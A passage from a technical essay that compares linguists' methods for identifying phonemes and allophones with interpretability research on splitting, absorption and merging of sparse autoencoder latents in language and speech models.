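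The expected answer is also less certain here than elsewhere, because the two tests don't determine whether the stop in *speak* belongs to /p/ or /b/, as with Twaddell's example of *spill*. If a model grouped the stop in *speak* with the one in *beak*, that grouping would differ from the usual analysis of English but wouldn't be clearly wrong.

### Learning the variants of a phoneme

A network can learn where allophones occur from unlabeled recordings. *Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers of generative CNNs trained on waveforms* (Beguš and Zhou, 2021) describes a network that turns 100 random numbers into about a second of sound. A second network scores how closely the output resembles real recordings. The training data were 4,930 sequences of a stop and a vowel from the beginnings of English words, and 533 with an [s] before the stop.

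The first network learned to produce a shorter puff of air when its output included an [s], so it learned something close to the complementary distribution of [pʰ] and [p]. However, a network with two unrelated units for the two environments would produce the same sounds, so the output doesn't show that the first network had grouped [pʰ] and [p] together.

Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2025) looked for variants inside larger models in *Leveraging Allophony in Self-Supervised Speech Models for Atypical Pronunciation Assessment*. They divided the activations for each English phoneme into 32 clusters and checked how well the cluster predicted the environment. They described the environment by the general type of the sounds on each side, such as "stop at the soft palate", or by the edge of the word. Their measure was:

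I(cluster; environment) / H(environment)

H is the uncertainty about the environment, and I is the amount by which knowing the cluster reduces it. The result is 0 if knowing the cluster doesn't reduce the uncertainty and 1 if it removes it completely. XLS-R and WavLM, the two speech models in the study, scored higher than MFCCs and mel spectrograms, and some layers scored above 0.7. These scores can be too high when there are few recordings for each combination of cluster and environment, so the comparison with MFCCs and mel spectrograms is more informative than the scores themselves.

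The recordings had no phonetic transcription, so the researchers used each phone's environment in place of an allophone label. Researchers later found that activations store information about neighbouring phones, which weakens this substitution. Two occurrences of a vowel could fall into different clusters because of the phone that follows, even if the vowels sounded the same.

The researchers used these clusters to detect unusual pronunciation. Their system compared each sound with 32 clusters of typical pronunciations of its phoneme. It gave the best results on four of five collections of speech by people with speech disorders or non-native accents, though usually by a small margin. In one collection, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.623 with human ratings, compared with 0.606 for the next best method.

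### What changes when a model learns words?

In these experiments, no speaker judges whether a word has changed. Minimal pairs of real words come closer to that kind of test. Sun, McIntosh and colleagues (*Prosodic ABX*, 2026) used them to test speech models on English stress, Japanese pitch accent and Mandarin tone. In Japanese, *hashi* means "chopsticks" or "bridge" depending on its pitch.

An ABX test takes two recordings of one word in a minimal pair and one recording of the other, and checks whether the two recordings of the same word have more similar activations. The method needs only a handful of examples, and its rankings of models and layers often stayed the same under different conditions. But it only measures whether a model represents a difference. To show that the model treats the difference as contrastive, a researcher would also need to test equally large differences that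 don't change the word.

In *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about words. They studied the English endings [s] in *lips*, [z] in *daughters* and [ɪz] in *cheeses*. Harris grouped these forms into one unit. They are variants of an ending, not allophones of one phoneme, since [s] and [z] distinguish *bus* from *buzz*.

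The researchers used wav2vec 2.0 and 100 hours of recordings with labelled words to train a linear map that brings recordings of the same word closer together and moves recordings of different words apart. They tested analogies such as *lip* is to *lips* as *daughter* is to *daughters*. For each analogy, they ranked about 334,000 recorded words by their similarity to the calculated answer. A rank of 0 is perfect, and random guessing gives about 94,000.

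In the original model, analogies between words with the same ending usually worked well, but most that mixed endings worked less well. Mixing nouns and verbs also worsened the average rank by 34.7 places. After the training on words, mixing endings had much less effect, and mixing nouns and verbs worsened the average rank by only 7.1 places. The trained map even worked for pairs such as *though* and *those*, which only look as if they differ by an ending. When the researchers used real plurals to predict these false ones, the average rank was 8.4 in the trained map and 76 in the original model.

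The researchers used 35 sets of words such as *bay*, *bays* and *base* to test whether the map had stopped distinguishing [s] from [z]. *Bays* ends in [z], which the rule for English endings requires after a vowel, while *base* ends in [s]. If the step from *lip* to *lips* meant "add [s]", the same step from *bay* should lead to *base*. It usually led to the word that followed the rule, such as *bays*, and for most sets it always did. Meaning alone can't explain this, because some sets used unrelated words such as *knew* and *news*.

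The map therefore grouped [s], [z] and [ɪz] as realisations of one ending without losing the difference between [s] and [z]. This is the clearest case here of a speech model separating a unit from its variants, although the unit is an ending rather than a phoneme. The word labels were important because they determined which differences between recordings the map ignored, much as a linguist relies on a speaker to say that two pronunciations are the same word. The map was linear, so the original activations already contained the information it used.

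### Do learned codes match phonemes?

Engineers often replace each activation with a code, such as the number of the nearest cluster. This turns a recording into a sequence of discrete units, which might correspond to phonemes.

In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Self-supervised Discrete Representations of Speech*, Abdullah, Shaik and colleagues (2023) compared the codes of two speech models with 40 categories of English sounds. Each model had 640 codes, though many went unused. Every category had more than one code. In wav2vec 2.0, the uncertainty about the code for a given sound averaged 3.97 bits, equivalent to a choice among about 16 equally likely codes. In a multilingual model, it averaged 3.52 bits, or about 11 codes. Vowels, which vary more with their surroundings and the speaker, had more varied codes than consonants.

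Similar sounds tended to share codes. The codes for /g/ were most like those for /k/, and a clustering program also paired /p/ with /b/ and /t/ with /d/. A linguist would test these as suspicious pairs, and all three contrast in English. The codes reflect how similar the sounds are, but not whether exchanging them would change a word.

Abdullah and colleagues also describe two earlier studies that seem to disagree. One found that codes represent events smaller than a phone and depend on context, while the other found that codes correspond strongly to phonemes. The studies disagree partly because they define a phoneme differently, but the result also depends on the direction of the comparison. *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training* finds a good match by starting with each code and checking which phonemes it overlaps in time. Starting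 with a phoneme usually yields many codes. We would expect both results if codes are pieces or variants of phonemes.

The benchmark *DiscoPhon* tests how well such codes can transcribe an unfamiliar language. Each system receives ten hours of unlabelled speech in one of 12 languages new to its model. In the easier version, the system produces 256 units, and the evaluators use labelled speech to assign each unit to its most frequent phoneme. In the harder version, the system must produce exactly one unit for each phoneme, plus one for silence.

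In the easier version, the best system had an average error rate of about 62% on the six test languages, with about 41% for Basque and 96% for Mandarin. Insertions made up 69% of its errors, often because the code changed in the middle of a phone. In the harder version, every system's error rate was above 110%, which is possible because inserted phonemes count as errors.

Its activations distinguished sounds much better, with an error rate of only about 5% in an ABX test on sequences such as /bag/ and /beg/. The system could therefore represent most differences between phonemes without having a stable unit for each one.

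*DiscoPhon* calls the 256 units "essentially allophonic variants", but the benchmark can't confirm this because its labels come from standard pronunciations and don't record which allophone a speaker used. The labels also leave out Mandarin tones. The paper suggests that a future system could start with many units and merge them step by step until it has the right number. Testing for minimal pairs and complementary distribution would be one way to decide which units to merge, but the benchmark's own systems don't do this.

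## Can complementary distribution reunite a feature that has been split?

SAE latents can be too narrow, like the speech codes in *DiscoPhon*, which are narrower than phonemes. In feature splitting, an SAE with a larger dictionary may replace one latent for mathematics with separate latents for algebra and geometry. If these narrow latents are like allophones, complementary distribution might help researchers find the ones that belong to the same feature.

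### Splitting and absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting using the first letter of a word. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, they found one latent for tokens beginning with a capital *L* and another for those beginning with a small *l*. They detected the split by training classifiers that could use only a few latents. Adding a second latent greatly improved the classifier for *L* but made little difference to the one for *N*.

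This split does little harm, because both latents are easy to interpret. The researchers were more concerned about a failure they named feature absorption, in which a general latent doesn't fire on certain inputs because a more specific latent already represents the general feature there. For example, one latent fires on most tokens that begin with *s*, but not on *short*. Another latent fires on *short* and also encodes the fact that the word begins with *s*.

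### Why does the sparsity penalty cause absorption?

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy model with four features, whose directions are at right angles to each other in a 50-dimensional space. The first feature is present with probability 0.25 and each of the others with probability 0.05. Every feature has strength 1 when present. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million artificial activations generated this way.

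When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly. The researchers then allowed the second feature to occur only when the first was present, just as the word *short* occurs only when a word begins with *s*. The second feature was still present 5% of the time. After this change, the first latent fired only when the first feature occurred without the second, and the direction of the second latent combined both features. The SAE still correctly recovered the two features that remained independent.

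The table compares the correct solution with the one the SAE learned. Each pair of numbers gives the strengths of the general and specific latents, with both directions scaled to length one.

| Features present | Share of inputs | Strengths without absorption | Strengths with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| General only | 20% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Both | 5% | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
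| Average total strength | | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The solutions with and without absorption both reconstruct every activation exactly. Training favors absorption because the sparsity penalty is proportional to the total strength of the latents, which absorption lowers. The encoder can easily switch the general latent off by subtracting the specific feature's strength from the general feature's.

Chanin and colleagues also prove that partial absorption lowers the penalty. Let p be the probability that both features are present, q the probability that the general feature occurs alone, and δ the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The average total strength is:

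p(2 − δ) + q

This falls steadily as δ rises, from 0.30 to 0.25 with the toy model's probabilities. The 0.25 is lower than the 0.27 in the table because the proof doesn't scale the specific latent's direction back to length one.

Some SAEs have no such penalty and keep only the k strongest latents. Training still favors absorption in these SAEs, because absorption frees one of the k places for another latent.

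The general latent doesn't always switch off completely. When the researchers let the general feature vary in strength, its latent sometimes fired weakly alongside the specific latent. When they let the specific feature occur alone 5% of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both features. A search for latents that never fire together would miss these cases.

### Absorption in language models

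In an early layer of Gemma-2-2B, the *s* latent described above scored 0.81 on a measure of classification where 1 is perfect. The direction of the *short* latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction a classifier learned for initial *s*, about a fifth of the *s* latent's. But on *short*, the *short* latent fired about five times as strongly as the *s* latent usually did, so it contributed a similar amount of the *s* direction.

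Chanin and colleagues tested this with interventions. When the model had to name the first letter of *short*, removing the *short* latent affected the answer far more than removing any other latent. After they took the *s* component out of the latent's direction, removing the latent no longer had much effect, so the model had been using that component.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in SAEs that had more latents or had fewer latents active at once. The measured rates are probably too low, because a case counts only if the general latent is completely off and a single other latent has a much larger effect than the rest.

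Later work has tried to explain and reduce both problems. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives splitting from the conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet, which require features to switch off separately. A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct each activation several times, first with a small set of latents and then with larger sets that include it. Because the small set must also work without the later latents, its general latents have to activate even in cases that a more specific latent could cover. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) reports that this greatly reduces splitting and absorption, but that redundant latents remain.

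### Are split latents like allophones?

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define splitting in terms of sets of inputs. If θ is the set of inputs on which a broad latent fires, and θ₁ to θᵣ are the sets for the narrower latents, then:

θ ≈ θ₁ ∪ θ₂ ∪ … ∪ θᵣ, with θⱼ ∩ θₗ ≈ ∅ for any two different parts

The narrow latents together cover the broad latent's inputs, and almost no input makes two of them fire. Zhang and colleagues link this lack of overlap to sparsity, since overlapping latents would fire at the same time.

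The allophones of a phoneme divide its occurrences in the same way, but so do the members of a larger class. For example, the voiceless stops of English divide into /p/, /t/ and /k/, which don't overlap but do contrast with each other. A researcher therefore also needs to know whether exchanging the narrow latents makes a difference.

Most published examples of splitting look more like the separate phonemes /p/, /t/ and /k/ than like allophones of one phoneme. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes latents for "punctuation mark and comma" and "punctuation mark and question", in an SAE with no latent for punctuation in general. Both are punctuation, but a comma and a question mark lead to different continuations. Algebra and geometry are also different subjects rather than one subject in two environments.

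The latents for *L* and *l* are harder to classify. Swapping one for the other might make no difference when the model has to name a word's first letter, but might turn *Lake* into *lake* when it has to copy the word exactly. The two words can also appear in the same context, such as after *the*, so the latents aren't in strict complementary distribution.

Absorption has a different parallel in speech. Some English speakers pronounce *can't* without a separate [n], and only the nasal vowel shows that the word contains /n/. That vowel isn't an allophone of /n/, because it also distinguishes *can't* from other words. Similarly, the *short* latent represents both the initial *s* and the word itself. Merging it with the general latent would lose the difference between *short* and *small*, so the researcher should instead move only the *s* component back to the general latent.

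A broad latent from another SAE can help identify a split. In a model of splitting by Suvorikova and colleagues, all the latents have the same direction, and each narrow latent fires on its own share of the broad latent's inputs. The co-activation between the broad latent and narrow latent i is then √(mᵢ/m), where m is the broad latent's average squared strength and mᵢ is narrow latent i's contribution to m. If two narrow latents contribute 80% and 20% of m, their co-activations with the broad latent are 0.89 and 0.45, and the squares add up to 1. But a broad latent that mixes two unrelated things would give the same result.

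### How often do unrelated latents never meet?

Suppose that two latents are unrelated and each fires on one token in 1,000. They fire together on one token in a million on average, so a researcher expects to see them together once in a sample of a million tokens. The probability of never seeing them together is:

(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37

More than a third of such pairs would therefore look mutually exclusive by chance. The last column of this table shows the calculation for an SAE with 20,480 latents, which has about 210 million pairs.

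| Tokens in the sample | Expected meetings per pair | Chance of no meeting | Expected pairs that never meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 37% | 77 million |
| 3 million | 3 | 5% | 10 million |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.005% | 9,500 |
| 20 million | 20 | 0.0000002% | fewer than 1 |

If latents fire a tenth as often, the test needs 100 times as much text to give the same results. It may need still more with real text, because a latent often fires many times in one document and then not at all in the next thousand.

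Measuring correlation doesn't remove the difficulty. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) uses the phi coefficient, which is 1 if two latents always fire together and 0 if they are independent. If two latents each fire on one token in 1,000, the lowest possible phi is about −0.001, which means they never fire together. In Levinson's SAE of 20,480 latents for GPT-2 large, 75.7% of pairs had a negative phi, and the median was about −0.0005. Most pairs in this dictionary therefore fire together slightly less often than independent latents would, and pairs that never fire together are hard to distinguish from them.

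### Phrases that exclude each other

Some pairs of latents can never fire on the same token, however much text we check. This would be true of a latent that fires only on *York* in *New York* and one that fires only on *course* in *of course*, since no token can be both *York* and *course*.

Comparing their environments doesn't help either. If the environment is the preceding word, the *York* latent occurs only after *New* and the *course* latent only after *of*, so they are in complementary distribution by the linguist's definition, like English [h] and [ŋ]. An SAE with 1,000 latents for two-word phrases, each with a different first word, would have 499,500 such pairs. Peperkamp and colleagues' divergence measure failed for the same reason when phones were numerous and narrow.

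Related latents can also exclude each other. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on embeddings that each represent a whole scientific abstract as one vector. They found "feature families", in which one general latent often fires together with several narrower ones. In a typical astronomy family, the general latent fired with a narrow one about 7 to 12 times as often as two narrow ones fired together. In computer science, it was only about 1 to 4 times as often. O'Neill and colleagues build the families from latents that fire together. Merging the narrow latents because they rarely fired together would have lost the distinctions between subtopics.

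### A stricter test for merging

A researcher who wants to merge two latents could require four things:

1. **Similar directions.** The latents' decoder directions are much closer than those of most pairs.
2. **Different surroundings.** The latents occur in different environments, which the researcher describes without the token on which they fire. Both latents must also fire often enough to rule out chance.
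3. **The same effect on the output.** Replacing either latent with the other at the same strength leaves the output nearly unchanged, in both kinds of environment.
4. **A predictive rule.** A short rule about the surroundings predicts which latent will fire in new text.

The rule corresponds to the last steps of the linguist's procedure. It must not mention the token, because a rule like "one latent fires on *York* and the other on *course*" would pass for any two words. The table gives the expected results for some of the examples above and for the imaginary plural-subject latents from the earlier comparison.

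| Pair | Similar directions | Different surroundings | Same effect | Rule about surroundings | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural subjects in questions and in statements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Merge |
| Initial *s* and *short* | Slightly | No | Only on the first letter | No | Separate the shared part |
| Comma and question mark | Probably | Partly | No | Partly | Keep apart |
| *New York* and *of course* | No | Yes | No | Yes | Keep apart |

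Researchers have tried most of these parts separately. Many methods compare directions, and Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues compared the tokens around each latent's firings. Chanin and colleagues measured effects by removing latents, but removal can't show that two latents are interchangeable if they never fire together. Showing that requires substituting one latent for the other.

Automatic descriptions of single latents already exist and are a starting point for the predictive rule. O'Neill and colleagues had one language model describe when a latent fires and another use that description to predict its firing on new abstracts. The median correlation between predicted and actual firing was 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science and 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy. A merging test would need a description that predicts which of two latents fires from the surroundings alone.

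### Similar directions can come from shared contexts

Requiring similar directions excludes many accidental pairs, but it still accepts pairs of words that merely occur in the same passages. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied this with small networks whose true features they knew. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each passage of Wikipedia text, and trained a network to compress this list to between 200 and 1,000 numbers and restore it.

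Interference between overlapping directions is mostly harmful when features occur independently, but *December* and *Christmas* often occur in the same passage. If their directions overlap, the reading for *Christmas* rises when *December* is present, usually correctly, so the interference helps the network restore the list.

The networks accordingly arranged words with related meanings in clusters and the months in a circle, with *Christmas* and *summer* near the months in which they usually occur. The clusters were clearest when a network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights, as it commonly does for language models.

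Prieto and colleagues found the same dependence on size with 12 artificial features that were correlated in a circle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it placed them all at right angles to each other. The features' correlations were the same at every size, so a cutoff for "similar" directions that works in one network may not work in another.

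*December* and *Christmas* would fail the merging test because they appear in the same surroundings but mean different things. A researcher who looked only at directions might merge them. These networks are much simpler than a language model, but their circle of months resembles the arrangement researchers have found for dates in language models.

### Does less co-occurrence mean better latents?

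Levinson tried to make latents more atomic, so that each represents a single concept. The method trains a second, much smaller SAE to copy the main SAE's decoder directions. If the smaller SAE can rebuild a latent's direction from a few shared parts, that latent is probably a blend of concepts. In earlier work that Levinson describes, a latent for Einstein broke down into parts for "scientist", "German" and "famous person".

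Levinson trained both SAEs together and added a penalty for each latent of the main SAE:

pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

Here d̂ᵢ is the small SAE's copy of direction dᵢ, and σ² controls how quickly the penalty falls as the copy gets worse. A perfect copy gives a penalty of 1 and a very poor one gives almost 0. The main SAE therefore learns directions that are hard to build from shared parts.

On GPT-2 large, the best setting changed the results as follows:

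| Measure | Ordinary SAE | SAE with the penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of phi | 0.00227 | 0.00210 | −7.5% |
| Interpretability score | 0.230 | 0.248 | +7.6% |
| Increase in the language model's prediction loss | 2.5% | 3.1% | +0.6 percentage points |

The squared error of the copied activations also rose by 9.3%. The interpretability score measures how well a language model can use a description of a latent to tell real examples from altered ones, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. Only 51.6% of the matched latents improved, so the gain was far from uniform. When Levinson made the penalty stronger, the latents co-occurred more than in the ordinary SAE. On the larger model Gemma 2 9B, the interpretability score rose by 8.6%, but the effects on co-occurrence were small and mixed, and the SAEs hadn't finished training.

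Lower co-occurrence is ambiguous evidence for Levinson's method, because absorption also produces it. In Chanin and colleagues' toy model, the phi coefficient between the general and the specific feature is about 0.40. After absorption, the two latents never fire together and their phi is about −0.11, almost three quarters smaller in magnitude, even though the latents are worse. The interpretability scores are therefore better evidence for the method.

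The method also divides latents. In the ordinary SAE, one latent fired on *too* in both *too hot* and *me too*, while the new SAE had a latent for each meaning. Their phi coefficients with the old latent were 0.710 and 0.799. If the new latents never fired together, the squares of these coefficients could add up to at most 1, but they add up to 1.14. If Levinson measured both coefficients on the same text, the two latents must sometimes fire on the same token, even though a single *too* rarely has both meanings. For three new latents that divide the uses of *let*, the squares add up to 0.90, which is consistent with a clean split.

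### Merging latents during training

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, come closer to merging. Their method doesn't combine latents in a finished SAE, but adds a penalty during training that encourages one latent to do the work of two. For each latent i, it finds the latent j with the most similar decoder direction and computes:

ρ² (‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

Here ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or 0 if the cosine is negative. The list zᵢ contains latent i's strength on each input in a training batch, and ‖zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of these strengths.

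If a feature has strength 1 on 100 inputs and one latent represents it, the square root of that latent's summed squared activations is 10. If two latents with the same direction divide the inputs equally, each has a square root of about 7.1, for a total of 14.1. The ordinary sparsity penalty is 100 either way, so it doesn't favor using one latent. If the two latents fired together on all 100 inputs at half strength, the new total would again be 10. The new penalty therefore applies most strongly to latents with similar directions that fire on different inputs, which is roughly the pattern linguists look for when identifying allophones.

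It also discourages absorption. On 100 typical inputs from the toy model, the ordinary penalty favours absorption because the total strength is 27 with it and 30 without it. The sum of the two square roots favours the solution without absorption, where it is 7.2 instead of 7.6. The directions are also at right angles in that solution, so ρ is zero and the new penalty disappears. Jin and colleagues prove that their penalty discourages absorption under a condition on the features' relative strengths, which held for 88.1% of the absorption pairs they checked.

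Jin and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. Their method reduced splitting and absorption without making the SAE's copies of the activations less accurate. Matryoshka SAEs reduced both further, but their copies were less accurate. When Jin and colleagues removed the weighting by similarity, absorption fell sharply but the copies became much worse. Training then pushed the SAE to merge units that had nothing in common, as a linguist might when ignoring phonetic similarity.

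The method covers only part of the stricter test, because it compares directions and firing but not surroundings, and it has no rule to predict which latent should fire. Requiring an accurate copy gives some protection against bad merges, since one latent for both *Monday* and *Tuesday* would lose information. But an SAE can also reduce the penalty by turning two directions away from each other, so lower similarity doesn't prove that it has merged anything. Jin and colleagues warn that their method may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar, and Prieto and colleagues' results suggest that such features could be common.

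Jin and colleagues also used interventions to test whether groups of latents control particular properties of the output. Their SAEs outperformed most alternatives and did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs. These tests compare whole dictionaries, so to check a particular merge, a researcher would have to take the two latents from an ordinary SAE and put each in the contexts where the other occurs.

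## Is there one right set of discrete units to find?

A researcher who merges two latents assumes that one way of dividing up a model's activations is better than another. Linguists disagree about whether this is true even of speech. *The Non-uniqueness of Phonemic Solutions of Phonetic Systems* (Chao, 1934) argues that a language's sounds can have several acceptable phonemic analyses, because linguists use these analyses for different purposes.

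### Where do the Mandarin palatals belong?

One of Chao's cases is the Mandarin palatals, consonants that speakers make with the tongue raised towards the hard palate. They include [ɕ], which sounds a little like the *sh* in *sheep*. Three other series of consonants never share an environment with the palatals. The table shows one consonant from each series. The vowel [y] is the one in French *tu*, and [j] and [ɥ] are the glides that correspond to [i] and [y].

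| Consonant | Before [i], [y], [j] or [ɥ] | Before other vowels and [w] |
|---|---|---|
| [ɕ], palatal | Yes, as in [ɕi] "wash" | No |
| [s], dental | No | Yes, as in [sa] "spread" |
| [x], velar, like the *ch* in *loch* | No | Yes |
| [ʂ], retroflex, with the tongue tip curled back | No | Yes |

The last three contrast with one another, so [ɕ] can belong with at most one of them, and its distribution gives no reason to choose. English [pʰ] posed the same problem, since it never shares an environment with [p] or unaspirated [t], but phonetic similarity gave a clear answer there. *Mandarin fricatives redux* (Lu 2013) explains that the evidence conflicts in Mandarin.

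Chao himself leaned towards grouping the palatals with the velars. In one word game, speakers insert *ai* and a [k] into a syllable, so [ma] becomes [mai ka]. But [liŋ] becomes [ljai tɕiŋ], with the palatal [tɕ] where the rule would give [k]. Mandarin also has four-syllable words that imitate noises, such as [tʰi li tʰu lu] for slurping, in which the first and third syllables begin with the same consonant. The word for eating fast, [ɕi li xu lu], fits this pattern only if [ɕ] and [x] count as one consonant.

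Other linguists reply that these patterns may be left over from an older pronunciation. Some assign the palatals to the dentals, partly because some speakers say [sj] where others say [ɕ]. Others make the palatals separate phonemes. The history of the language doesn't settle the question, because some palatals descend from velars and others from dentals. In *“Non-uniqueness” Dies Hard*, Fu (1982) tried later measures of how simple an analysis is, found that they gave different results, and concluded that Chao's problem was still unsolved.

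### Can explicit criteria pick the best analysis?

*From non-uniqueness to the best solution in phonemic analysis* (Duanmu, 2017) argues that linguists can find a best phonemic analysis. Their analyses differ partly because they make different choices about how finely to cut words into phones before they apply the two tests. Chao pointed out that [tsʰ] could be one sound or a sequence of [t], [s] and [h]. Finer cuts give fewer phonemes but more complicated syllables.

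Duanmu compares four ways of dividing the 326 syllables of Chengdu Chinese into units, leaving out tone. In the names of the analyses, C is a consonant, G a glide, V a vowel and X either a vowel or a consonant. The traditional CGV analysis treats everything after the glide as a single unit, which the table counts as a vowel.

| Analysis | The word for "wear" | Consonants | Vowels | Total phonemes | Criteria met, out of seven |
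|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGV | [tsʰ] [u] [an] | 19 | 16 | 35 | 1 |
| CV | [tsʰ] [ua] [n] | 19 | 23 | 42 | 0 |
| Finest | [t] [s] [h] [u] [a] [n] | 12 | 7 | 19 | 5 |
| CVX | [tsʰʷ] [a] [n] | 39 | 7 | 46 | 7 |

By Duanmu's criteria, a good analysis makes it easy to state which syllables rhyme and what the rhyming part can contain. It helps explain why about 86% of the syllables that the sounds could form don't exist. It is economical, agrees with phonetic measurements, and gives syllables a consistent size. It also avoids giving any phoneme two opposite values of one distinctive feature. If [ai] were a single phoneme, it would need opposite values because the tongue starts low and ends high.

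Duanmu scores the finest analysis and the CVX analysis as equally economical, although the finest has 19 phonemes and CVX has 46. The finest analysis has only 12 consonants, but they also combine into 27 clusters at the beginnings of syllables, which makes 39 possible beginnings. CVX has the same 39 and treats each as a single consonant. Duanmu therefore uses phonetics and syllable size to choose between the two. If [tsʰ] were three consonants, syllables that begin with it should last longer than syllables that begin with one consonant. In recordings of six speakers, one syllable with a single initial consonant lasted 335 milliseconds, while three syllables with three initial consonants under the finest analysis lasted between 317 and 339.

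The result is less decisive than a score of seven out of seven suggests. Duanmu had defended the CVX analysis since 1990, and several of the criteria overlap because they concern syllable structure. The recordings were of standard Mandarin, and in a larger collection of Mandarin syllables the type with the most phonemes did last longest, which Duanmu admits the CVX analysis doesn't explain. A linguist who weighted the criteria differently might choose another analysis. Even so, Duanmu's method makes the choice open to argument, because an opponent has to say which criterion is wrong.

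Duanmu also removes the puzzle of the palatals by changing the transcription. Linguists had written the Chengdu word for "sharp" with a glide after the palatal, as [tɕjan]. No two words differ only in having [tɕj] or [tɕ], so Duanmu leaves the glide out and writes [tɕan]. This word now forms minimal pairs with [tsan], "praise", and [kan], "dry", so the palatals are separate phonemes. The new transcription treats the glide as part of the consonant instead of part of its environment, though the pronunciation is the same.

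### Do two SAEs find the same latents?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, which means that no unit divides into smaller ones. To test completeness on GPT-2 Small, they added latents one at a time from an SAE with 1,536 latents to one with 768. Some latents worsened the smaller SAE's reconstructions of the model's activations because they duplicated information it already represented. Others improved the reconstructions, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Most of these had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent direction in the smaller SAE. In total, 657 latents fell below that cutoff, including one for the phrase *make sure*.

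Larger SAEs are more complete but often less atomic. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE could describe them with six latents, two of which fire on a blue square, or with nine latents, one for each combination. If the dictionary is large enough, the sparsity penalty favours the nine latents, because one latent needs less total strength than two. The penalty favours absorption for the same reason.

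To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, of the kind that Levinson later used, on the directions of 49,152 latents. It represented each direction with about four of its 2,304 components. The latent for rugby, for example, broke down into parts that included sports, words starting with *R* and references to Ireland. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise researchers to choose the size of SAE that suits the task, which is much the same advice that Chao gave linguists.

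Bloch wanted two linguists with the same data and the same instructions to reach the same analysis. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran a similar test on SAEs. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They then matched the latents in each pair one to one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoders and once using the decoders. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings paired it with the same latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

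The two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. The two trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared only 30%. When the researchers trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Unmatched latents were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest latent in the other SAE was unrelated.

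A cutoff of 0.7 treats correspondence between latents as yes-or-no, though it may be a matter of degree. Suvorikova and colleagues instead let one latent correspond partly to several others. They weight each latent by its average squared firing strength, then distribute the weight of one SAE's latents among the other's, sending as much as possible to latents that fire on the same tokens. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, two SAEs each had a latent that fired on *mom*, *dad* and *my*. Almost all of the first latent's weight, 98.75%, went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight, so the second latent corresponds only partly to the first.

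Suvorikova and colleagues repeated the comparison on three more language models, including GPT-2 Small and Pythia 160M. Across these three models and two SAE sizes, weak latents that together held about 10% of the weight accounted for 28–40% of the mismatch. In the tiny model, the same trained SAEs also disagreed about 2.6% more on stories about families than on stories about animals, though this difference didn't appear consistently in the larger models.

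### Is the disagreement in the model or in the SAE?

The SAEs in each comparison were trained on the same network, so a difference between networks can't explain why they differ. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to training. The quantity that SAE training reduces has many local minima, solutions that no small adjustment can improve, and the random starting point determines which one the SAE reaches.

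Several of their results fit this explanation. Longer training increased the overlap between SAEs, and SAEs with a penalty on the total strength of their latents agreed more than those that keep only the *k* strongest latents. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs with such a penalty had found that more than 90% of latents in GPT-2 were shared. The method can also find a unique answer when the problem is easy, as when Chanin and colleagues' toy SAE recovered four independent features perfectly.

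But the activations may be partly responsible. Suppose that part of an activation can be any point in a disc, with all directions equally common. Any two axes at right angles describe the disc equally well, so the random seed would determine which pair an SAE learns. A researcher could separate the two explanations by comparing how accurately the disagreeing SAEs copy activations and how many latents they use. If one is much less accurate or uses far more latents, its training probably got stuck. If very different dictionaries do equally well on both measures, accuracy and sparsity aren't enough to choose between them.

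The network may also have no unique set of units. Researchers often define features as the basic elements of the algorithm that a network carries out. The essay *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* objects that the network may not truly implement any single clean algorithm. Different sets of features could then belong to different, equally good approximations of what the network does.

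### What could play the part of Duanmu's criteria?

Economy alone won't settle which set of units is right. In the example of colours and shapes, naming one of three colours and one of three shapes takes about 1.58 bits each, or 3.17 in total. Naming one of nine equally common combinations also takes 3.17 bits. Six latents look more economical than nine only if one ignores how they combine, just as 12 consonants look more economical than 39 only if one ignores clusters.

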